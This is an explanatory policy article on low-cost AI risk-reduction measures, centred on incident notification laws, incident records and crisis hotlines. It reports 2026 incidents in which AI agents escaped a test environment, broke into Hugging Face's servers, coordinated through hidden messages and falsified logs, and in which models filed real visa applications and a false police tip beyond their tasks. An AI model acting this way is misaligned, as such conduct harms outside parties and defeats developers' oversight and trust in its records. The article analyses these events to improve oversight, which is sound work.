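# Low-cost AI risk-reduction measures to prepare before a crisis

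## What low-cost AI risk-reduction measures are

Low-cost AI risk-reduction measures are arrangements that help governments and AI companies deal with dangerous events involving AI without requiring anyone to give up much. One example is a law requiring companies to tell the government when one of their models escapes from a test environment. Another is a hotline on which Washington can ask Beijing whether a strange event was an attack or an accident. Researchers have proposed such measures since at least 2020, and the idea became more pressing in 2026, when AI agents escaped their developers' control. The measures are attractive largely because a government that has prepared could adopt one within weeks of a serious incident, whereas negotiating a treaty can take years.

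### Incidents and the four families of measures

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or escapes the limits its operators set, or nearly does either. Some official definitions are narrower. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a report for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, drew on more than 30 existing frameworks. It reserves the word "incident" for actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss, an "AI hazard". An "AI disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

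The choice of definition matters once a law depends on it. If a model broke out of the computer system where engineers were testing it, and they caught it within the hour, before it damaged anything, Perset and Aranda would class that as a hazard. A law requiring companies to report "incidents" in their sense would not cover it, even though a government would want to know about it. The wider definition would cover it along with a great many trivial events, so a workable law also needs a trigger, a written condition that determines which incidents a company must report.

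Notification is the family of measures closest to the event itself. It means promptly telling a named recipient about an incident that they may have to act on, so that officials learn the facts while they can still respond. Developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, hold most of the information about what those models can do and how they fail, so a government may not learn of a danger unless a developer reports it.

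An incident record is a collection of reports about many incidents, kept so that other people can learn from them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for this information: preventing repeats, spotting new risks, checking whether safeguards work, and estimating risks for insurers. Records and notifications both begin with somebody reporting something, but they need different contents. The common format in OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) has 29 criteria, which suits a researcher comparing cases but is too long for an urgent notification to a duty officer.

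A crisis channel, or hotline, is a standing line of communication between governments for use in an emergency. Rivals can use it to find out what happened before they decide how to respond. A declaration is a public statement of policy by one or more states that is not backed by inspections or penalties. In the declarations most relevant to AI, states promise that humans will keep control of military decisions, above all the decision to use nuclear weapons. These promises are meant to reassure other states that no machine will start a war by itself.

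Crisis channels and declarations are confidence-building measures, an older kind of diplomatic tool that rivals use to lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting their capabilities. Notification duties and incident records can serve the same purpose between states, but they also have a domestic use, between a company and its own government.

### What "low-cost" means

Low-cost measures require few political concessions as well as little money. They do not limit which AI systems anyone may build, and they do not give rivals the right to inspect laboratories or military bases. They also usually don't need a treaty that a legislature would have to ratify, although imposing a duty on companies does require an ordinary domestic law.

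The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 fits this description. Lonergan (2026) observed in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the planned talks and channel would not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and that they included no enforcement or verification. She therefore treats them as confidence-building measures and not as arms control, in which states agree to forgo certain weapons or uses of them.

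*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) points out that these measures can also take less time and money to negotiate than a treaty, because they can involve fewer parties. It adds that a government unwilling to stake its credibility on a treaty may still join something voluntary, and that states can easily modify or discard such measures. Easy exit weakens the commitment, but it is partly why a government will sign quickly.

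A cap on training more powerful models is not a low-cost measure, because it could take away a company's next product and a country's lead over its rivals. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), an opinion piece, calls for giving the government legal authority in advance to shut down a dangerous AI system the moment a crisis begins. This is not a low-cost measure either, though it may well be a good idea. Companies stand to lose revenue, customers stand to lose a service they rely on, and legislators have to settle who may give the order and on what evidence. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US federal government, draws a similar distinction between investing in preparedness, which the government can do without affecting innovation, and halting the development or deployment of a dangerous system, which an actual emergency may require.

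Low-cost measures mostly help people to coordinate, which is useful in nearly any emergency but seldom enough to end one. There is a little evidence for this in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which rated how much various government capabilities would help in a set of invented AI crises. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. But when the team counted only capabilities strong enough to stop the crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of the scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing an AI deployment. The pattern is believable, though the individual numbers deserve little weight because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, and each at most twice.

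Low-cost measures still involve risk and effort. A developer that reports an incident may expose trade secrets or its users' data, and a hotline needs staff who are on duty and have permission to speak.

### Where the idea comes from

Confidence-building measures became prominent during the Cold War. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In June 1963 they signed a memorandum creating a hotline between their leaders. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre recount this history in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security. They explain that both governments accepted that war was possible but wanted to avoid one that nobody had chosen. In 1972, after five years of negotiation, the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment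 between their navies and provided for regular consultation. In 1975 a European security conference in Helsinki formally recognised the concept of confidence-building measures.

Horowitz and Scharre divide confidence-building measures into four areas: sharing information, admitting inspectors and observers, agreeing on "rules of the road" for military forces, and limiting military readiness and operations. Some of these require a state to give up a good deal, such as letting in inspectors or keeping its forces at lower readiness. The low-cost proposals for AI come mainly from information-sharing and partly from the rules of the road.

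Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued that these Cold War tools offered one model for managing the risks of military AI. The 2021 report turned the suggestion into a list of measures. If an autonomous ship or aircraft fires on another country's forces, that country may be unable to tell whether a political leader ordered the shot or the software did something no commander wanted. To address this problem, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the one for navies. States would agree on how such machines should behave around each other, could tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and might add a hotline for incidents in progress. Outsiders could judge whether a drone was keeping to the rules by watching what it does, even though they cannot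 see its code.

They also proposed that nuclear powers agree to keep every launch decision under strict human control. This would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. They offered all of these measures for study without advocating any particular one, and they acknowledged drawbacks. A state that fears losing its leadership in a first strike may see an automatic response as a useful deterrent. A country that holds back on military AI because it believes its rivals are following a code of conduct is vulnerable if they cheat.

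By 2023 attention had widened from weapons to include foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop that brought AI companies together with people from government, universities and civil society. Shoker and colleagues published the resulting list of measures, which includes crisis hotlines, incident sharing, documents describing each model's limits, labels for AI-generated content, joint testing, and tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through their response to an invented crisis. The important change was that private companies would have to take part. They build most of these models, so an arrangement among governments alone would leave out the people who know what happened in an incident.

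Incident sharing also has civilian precedents. Aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity all circulate reports of accidents and near misses to prevent future accidents. The workshop participants liked these precedents but could not say which model behaviours should count as incidents, why a company would volunteer the information, or how anyone could check a report's accuracy while respecting intellectual property and privacy.

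### Why the drafts have to exist beforehand

Past emergencies suggest that these measures need to be prepared in advance, even though they all look simple enough to improvise. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, compares the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. It concludes that crises speed up existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones, and that the political opportunity to act closes as attention moves elsewhere. Existing central banks and finance ministries handled the financial crisis. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its own defences afterwards, but Chatham House found that very little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism.

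The paper's best example of successful preparation is a US-led draft agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial chemicals. The draft was complete years before governments were willing to agree on it, and Chatham House credits it with speeding up the deal they reached in 2016.

Three selected crises and one treaty amendment do not prove a general rule, but the time new measures take also suggests that in the first days after a shock, officials can adopt only what somebody has already written. The Moscow–Washington hotline was a single link between two capitals, yet it came about eight months after the Cuban crisis. Domestic law is slow as well, even when a text already exists. In July 2026, six members of the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of the most advanced AI, seven weeks after its discussion draft. *Congress Moves at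 Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes that interval as fast for Congress on any subject, and introduction is only the first step in passing a bill.

A serious objection is that people prepare for the wrong crisis. Mengesha and colleagues cite pandemic influenza, which topped the British government's register of risks from 2008 to 2020. The government's preparations did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread, and they worked badly against COVID-19. The researchers recommend preparing whatever is useful across many different crises, starting with who will act and with what authority, money and expertise. In most of the cases they rated, a government could not have had the capability ready in time without preparing it beforehand. The objection counts heavily against detailed plans for one imagined disaster, but much less against measures such as a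 contact list.

Lack of preparation can also push governments into overreacting. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that a future AI shock could leave policymakers with only one option, either cracking down or accepting the new model's place in society. A modest measure that is ready to sign gives them another option.

### Changing what people do, or showing intention

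However cheap, popular or fully drafted a measure is, it accomplishes something only if it leads someone to know or do something they otherwise would not have. If a law requires a developer to tell a particular office about an escaped model within a day, and the developer complies, an official learns of the escape within that day. But if a government that never planned to automate its nuclear weapons announces that it will not do so, it shows its intention without changing what its forces do. Horowitz and Scharre come close to conceding that their own nuclear proposal would change little. They reason that cheating would do the other parties little harm because most states would presumably sign only if the promise already matched their practice.

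Declarations can still affect decisions. The same paper notes that officials inside a ministry can cite a public statement of principle when they argue for more caution, and the statement has an effect if it helps them win the argument. Working equipment doesn't guarantee an effect either. In February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon had crossed the United States, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his Chinese counterparts on an existing hotline, but they refused the call.

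## Notification of governments by AI developers

In 2026 one of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation.

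For a notification to help, the developer must detect the incident, judge whether it meets the legal trigger, and send a useful account to the right recipient before the deadline. The recipient must then protect any secrets in the report and act on the danger. OpenAI's message to Australia was late and badly addressed. Most problems in 2026 arose earlier in the process, because events that alarmed governments did not meet the legal triggers.

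### Two incidents from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in an internal cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where companies and researchers share AI models. The agents had exploited a software flaw to reach the internet without authorisation, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. About 1,200 of them found a message board where agents were leaving one another secret messages, and 700 joined the attack. They also faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in and gave outside investigators, including the evaluator METR, limited access.

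The incident at the State Department did far less damage. Anthropic had told a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them and found no compromise of its systems. The model filed one application in May and the other 19 in August, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan 2026). Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October and the next day published a report covering several such incidents.

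### Detecting an incident

A developer can't report an incident until it has detected it. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticised the delay, but most of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip. A strict deadline counted from discovery would have shortened the delay by perhaps a week.

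Incidents are even harder to detect when agents falsify the logs that engineers rely on, as they did at OpenAI. The company acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, well before the attack on Hugging Face. Engineers may see an anomaly for weeks before they recognise it as an incident, and under most reporting laws the deadline starts only then. Such a deadline gives developers no reason to look harder, and may even reward them for not looking. Senior European Commission officials said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks.

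### Judging it against the trigger

California's reporting duty applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, such a company must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
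- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

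OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack and escaped their developer's control, which is the kind of conduct SB 53 lists. But they injured no one and caused nowhere near a billion dollars in damage, so only the law's clause on deception could apply. Faking activity logs looks like deceiving the developer, and the cybersecurity test OpenAI had set the agents was not obviously an evaluation designed to elicit deception, which the clause exempts. The clause also requires that the behaviour demonstrate a materially increased risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it did, and under SB 53 the developer makes the first judgement.

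At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His reading is defensible, although one could argue that the break-in did meet the threshold under the deception clause.

The emergency provision in SB 53 has the same limitation. A developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm that has already happened. A developer that regains control of a dangerous model before it harms anyone therefore has to report the event only if the model deceived the developer.

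New York copied California's four definitions word for word into its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Fischer and Presta describe the definition in Illinois's SB 315 as essentially the same, and add that no breakout so far has clearly met that standard.

### Deadline, recipient and content

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, which is a long time for software that runs around the clock. The outside investigators at OpenAI studied 18 days of agent activity, from 26 June to 13 July. If OpenAI had discovered a notifiable incident on 26 June, it could have waited until 11 July to report it.

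The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The reasonable-belief standard matters more than the number of hours because it would stop a company from delaying its report until it finishes an internal investigation, as OpenAI did with Australia. Both states allow developers to amend a report later, so a company loses little by reporting before it knows everything.

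Both states require the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A tired engineer could complete that in half an hour. Neither state expressly requires the facts an official would want first, such as whether the danger is continuing and which outsiders the model has reached.

In California the report goes to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), whose *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can file confidentially. In New York it will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. New York also requires large developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, to name a first, second and third point of contact for the office's questions. Neither state's reporting provisions oblige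 a developer to tell the victim, so a company whose agent is inside someone else's network could comply fully by reporting to the state without telling the network's owner.

### Confidentiality and what the recipient can do

Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so journalists and competitors cannot obtain them through a records request. Officials may share the reports with other parts of government. The codified text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal database, also requires an anonymised and aggregated public account of incidents each year, starting on 1 January 2027.

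California's office must review each report and may forward it, but the reporting provisions do not authorise it to demand logs or order a developer to stop a test. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a company that breaks the law. The EU AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers. The Commission can demand information from the developer of a powerful general-purpose model, and can ultimately require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

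### The rules side by side

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees them, "without undue delay". The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for companies that sign it, including OpenAI. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

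In China, the duty to notify the government comes from cybersecurity law. In September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued measures on reporting national cybersecurity incidents, and they took effect that November. They cover anyone in China who operates a network, including companies that offer AI services online.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
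| California's SB 53, in force | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident, defined as in California | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for large developers |
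| EU AI Act, in force | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice, voluntary | The harms in the AI Act, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office | None of its own |
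| China's cybersecurity reporting measures, in force | Cybersecurity incident graded "relatively major" or worse | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other companies | Sector regulators and police for critical infrastructure; provincial cyberspace authorities for most others | Penalties under existing cybersecurity law |
| White House demand of October 2026 | Incident involving a developer's models | Immediately | Federal government | None named |

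New York requires every company that trains a model above the computing threshold to report, but the law's penalty provision lets the attorney general seek fines only from large developers. A small company with a very capable model would therefore face no fine under that provision for failing to report.

The Chinese deadlines are by far the shortest, but the measures cover a different kind of event, namely harm to networks, information systems and data. If a Chinese company's agents broke into another firm's servers and caused serious damage, someone, most obviously the servers' owner, would have to report it within hours. The measures would probably not cover an agent that escaped from a test without harming a network.

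### The White House demand

On 9 October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force unveiled only days earlier, told developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the news, for Axios. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the visa applications had spurred this first "action" by the task force.

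The task force called disclosure a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. According to Aydogan, its statement did not specify how the obligation would be enforced or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Seven weeks later, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts, so it is hard to call the demand binding in the way that SB 53 is. Developers might well comply anyway, since most want government contracts or at least the administration's goodwill.

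A few days after the statement, the task force held its first formal meeting. It told Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still described US reporting requirements as resting largely on state rules, with companies deciding how, when and what to report. Michael's process would need to specify what triggers a report, which office receives it, and from what point "immediately" is counted.

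State law could give that process more force than the White House has given it. California and New York both allow their offices to accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state deadline, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses this route violates state law if it breaks the federal standard. If Michael produced a written standard that met the conditions, a state attorney general could enforce it against developers that had opted in, even if it carried no federal penalty.

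### Who had to be told about Hugging Face

California officials interpreted the state's law as not requiring OpenAI to report the break-in. New York's law was not yet in force, and the White House had not yet made its demand. That left the EU, where OpenAI did notify the AI Office.

Commentators disagree about whether it had to do so. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Lawfare, 2026) that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful that the break-in was reportable, because it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, which supports Bastians and Herbosch, but its guidance is not binding.

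On either view, the argument for a legal duty to report depends heavily on what the agents happen to damage. If an engineer had shut them down a minute before they reached Hugging Face, the argument would have been much weaker, even though OpenAI's controls would have failed in the same way.

The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which is more than any American recipient could have done under the state reporting laws. It has had less success in getting companies to report incidents. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it must be reported. *The EU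 AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### Who had to be told about the visa forms

None of the rules then in force clearly required Anthropic to tell anyone. The forms injured nobody and cost very little. A model that submits a real form because the practice one will not load has not deceived its developer, so California's fourth definition does not apply either. The forms caused none of the harms in the AI Act, and it would be hard to call them a serious cybersecurity breach, since nobody had broken into anything.

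Anthropic told the State Department anyway, about five months after the first application and at least five weeks after the last. The White House demand came the following day. Even if the demand had already been in place, it didn't specify whether "immediately" meant after the form was submitted, after an engineer noticed it, or after someone worked out what it was.

A company that accidentally files false applications with a government department should have to tell the department. The consequences were trivial in this case, but officials who receive a batch of strange applications may reasonably suspect fraud or an attack, and only the developer can tell them it was an accident.

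### Near misses and internal models

The obvious fix is to require developers to report more kinds of events. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and use inside the company. State law already covers some of this. A developer in California must say whether an incident involved internal use, and a large developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the harm thresholds and the exception for certain evaluations exclude many events that happen before a model's release.

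Earlier proposals had a similar gap. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compared AI development with nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research, and recommended a legally mandated regime to counter threats to national security. The regime was designed for incidents after deployment, so it would have been poorly suited to agents that broke out of an internal test.

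A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is reasonable because developers deliberately try to make models misbehave in tests, and a duty to report every failure would overwhelm the recipient with routine results.

One workable trigger for notification would be that a model, without instructions to do so, had acted on a computer system outside the control of its developer and the developer's test partners. This would cover the incidents involving Hugging Face, the visa forms, the Philadelphia tip and the Medicare portal, but not the many failures that stay inside a laboratory. Engineers could apply it easily because they would not have to estimate the probability of 50 deaths. It would miss a model that sabotaged its developer from within, so the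 rules would still need a clause on deception like California's, preferably without the requirement to demonstrate catastrophic risk.

Political resistance to such changes has weakened. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. New York may not need a new statute, because the RAISE Act authorises its office to consider additional reporting requirements by regulation.

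The narrow trigger also makes it hard to tell whether companies are complying. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If a law covers almost no events and keeps its reports confidential, outsiders cannot distinguish a compliant company with nothing to report from one that is hiding a reportable event.

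### Fear of liability

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that these facts are as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as they are to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The public-records exemptions keep a report from the press but do little to stop its use against the company. California's office may share it with other state agencies, and New York's office must consider sending it to the attorney general, who can sue.

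California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state considers the attack on Hugging Face a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in, notified the EU and let in outside investigators. Seeing this, a cautious lawyer at another developer might conclude that it is better to write down as little as possible.

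The suit is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. It challenges the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and a company that conceals an attack on somebody else's servers still risks being sued when the victim discovers it. Anthropic reported the visa forms in October, after California's attorney general had announced an investigation of OpenAI, so the prospect of legal trouble did not stop every company from reporting. But Anthropic's incident was embarrassing and harmless, so the company risked little by disclosing it. Disclosure is harder to expect when a failure is serious and nobody outside the company has noticed it.

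Criminal law adds only limited pressure on AI developers to notify governments. Fischer and Presta explain that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof of intentional access without authorisation, and that no party is clearly responsible when an AI system acts by itself.

GovAI proposes piloting a safe harbour, which would give a company some legal protection in return for a candid, early report. If the safe harbour covered the underlying conduct, a reckless developer could gain immunity just by reporting it. A narrower version would prevent officials from using the report as evidence but let them prove negligence by other means. China's measures fall between these two versions, allowing the authorities to reduce or waive a penalty if an operator had taken reasonable precautions, handled the incident properly and reported it on time.

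Penalties for failing to report encourage developers to notify governments, but the American ones are small. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is a minor expense for a company with revenues above $500 million and could be far less than the cost of a lawsuit that the report might provoke. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover is a stronger deterrent, but the Commission gained the power to impose it only on 2 August 2026, after the break-in.

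### Recipients who cannot respond

A prompt notification accomplishes little if the recipient does not understand it. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues (2026) count sorting incident information by urgency among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They also call on the state to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems and to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

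California chose an emergency office, which is used to acting quickly, and placed the portal with its cybersecurity centre, while New York chose a financial regulator used to supervising reluctant companies. The RAISE Act also charges large developers proportionate shares of the New York office's expenses. This seems better than relying on the annual budget, since the companies that create the work pay for it. But funding alone will not supply staff who can read an agent's logs, and AI companies are trying to hire the same people.

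The recipient does not always need that expertise. Hugging Face could close its servers to an intruder, the State Department could discard 20 applications, and the Philadelphia police could drop a false lead. Each needed only to know what had happened, which is a strong reason to require developers to tell the affected organisation directly, at the same time as the regulator. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, also emphasises getting timely and actionable information to the right people. If the Australian government had published an emergency address with someone on duty, OpenAI would have had no excuse for writing to its public inbox.

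### Early warning of dangerous capabilities

All these duties begin after something has gone wrong. A developer's own tests may show much earlier that a model can do something dangerous, such as find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. A government that learned of this before the model's release, or before a rival built a similar one, would have time to repair its own systems.

Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in the US House of Representatives on 25 June 2026, shortly before the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering them, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would report the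 most serious incidents to congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours. It would also decide which models the law covers and set the reporting thresholds, in consultation with developers and other experts.

Leaving the thresholds to a department makes them easier to update than California's statutory definitions. It also gives developers a say in how much they will have to report, and no reporting could be required until the department had finished setting the thresholds. Once in effect, the law could give officials considerably earlier warning. OpenAI detected irregular activity among its agents in May. If a seven-day rule had been in force and the activity had crossed the threshold, federal officials would have heard about it weeks before the attack.

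Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an existing agreement among developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information with one another about exploitable flaws, threats to their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. Sharing this information may help competitors secure their own models, but it does not inform officials who could protect a power grid or a hospital.

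## Shared records and investigations of AI incidents

A prompt notification can limit the damage from one incident, but it does little to stop another company from making the same mistake. Hugging Face needed only a warning in July 2026, but other developers needed to know how and why OpenAI's agents had coordinated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents passed messages through a shared store of software packages that did not isolate its users from one another. Many of them started looking for ways to cheat because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. Even months later, a developer that learned this could isolate its own package store and remove impossible tasks from its tests.

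A shared incident record exists to pass on lessons from incidents. The Frontier Model Forum argues for keeping it separate from formal notification, because companies will tell their peers less about a problem if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report. Mixing the two also harms notification, because reports are unreliable when companies have to explain the root cause before they have found it. A regulator does better to ask for a short notice at once and a full account weeks later.

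### What a record needs

Setting up an incident record means deciding what belongs in it, how to grade severity, who submits, reads and analyses reports, and whether to remove names. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examined nine safety-critical industries and found that their reporting systems differ on most of these points, including whether they accept near misses and whether reporting is compulsory.

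Companies need a shared definition of an incident, because those using different definitions will file different events. In October 2026 the US agencies for standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA) proposed one in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or the means of human oversight. An event does not count if an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. Hoefer adds that a control incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected, and that the agencies separately define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

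The OECD's definitions depend on harm, while the American one depends on whether the agent crossed a boundary. The model that submitted real visa forms harmed almost nobody, so the event would be at most a hazard under the OECD's definitions, but it looks very much like a control incident under the American one. The American definition is better for learning how agents fail, though developers will disagree about which actions are "significant".

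The reporting form also has to be short enough for people to complete. The OECD considered 88 criteria for its common reporting framework, kept 29, and made seven of them mandatory. Someone in a hurry can fill in those seven and leave the rest to an analyst.

Developers know the most about what causes incidents, but publishing what they know could reveal trade secrets, and a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help an attacker repeat the method. These are good reasons to keep two versions of a report. Other developers and security agencies could read the technical version immediately, and the public version could be released once engineers had fixed the flaw. The public version can still include substantial detail. For example, METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 of them verbatim, and METR paraphrased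 others.

### The records that exist

The largest public collection is the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025), which draws on news coverage and listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, and the monitor then picks out the ones that concern AI incidents or hazards.

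Because a hazard is anything that could plausibly lead to harm, the automated system applies the label to many speeches and discussions. In September 2026 the monitor listed as hazards a speech in which the head of the Australian bank ANZ warned about job losses, and a disagreement over whether AI might crash the price of Bitcoin. It also listed a forum in Beijing where experts called for more dialogue between the United States and China on AI safety. One entry combined the break-in at Hugging Face with an unrelated copyright lawsuit that also involved OpenAI. The monitor is useful for finding out what journalists are writing about, and the OECD has used it to sort the coverage into 14 themes and track which ones gain or lose attention.

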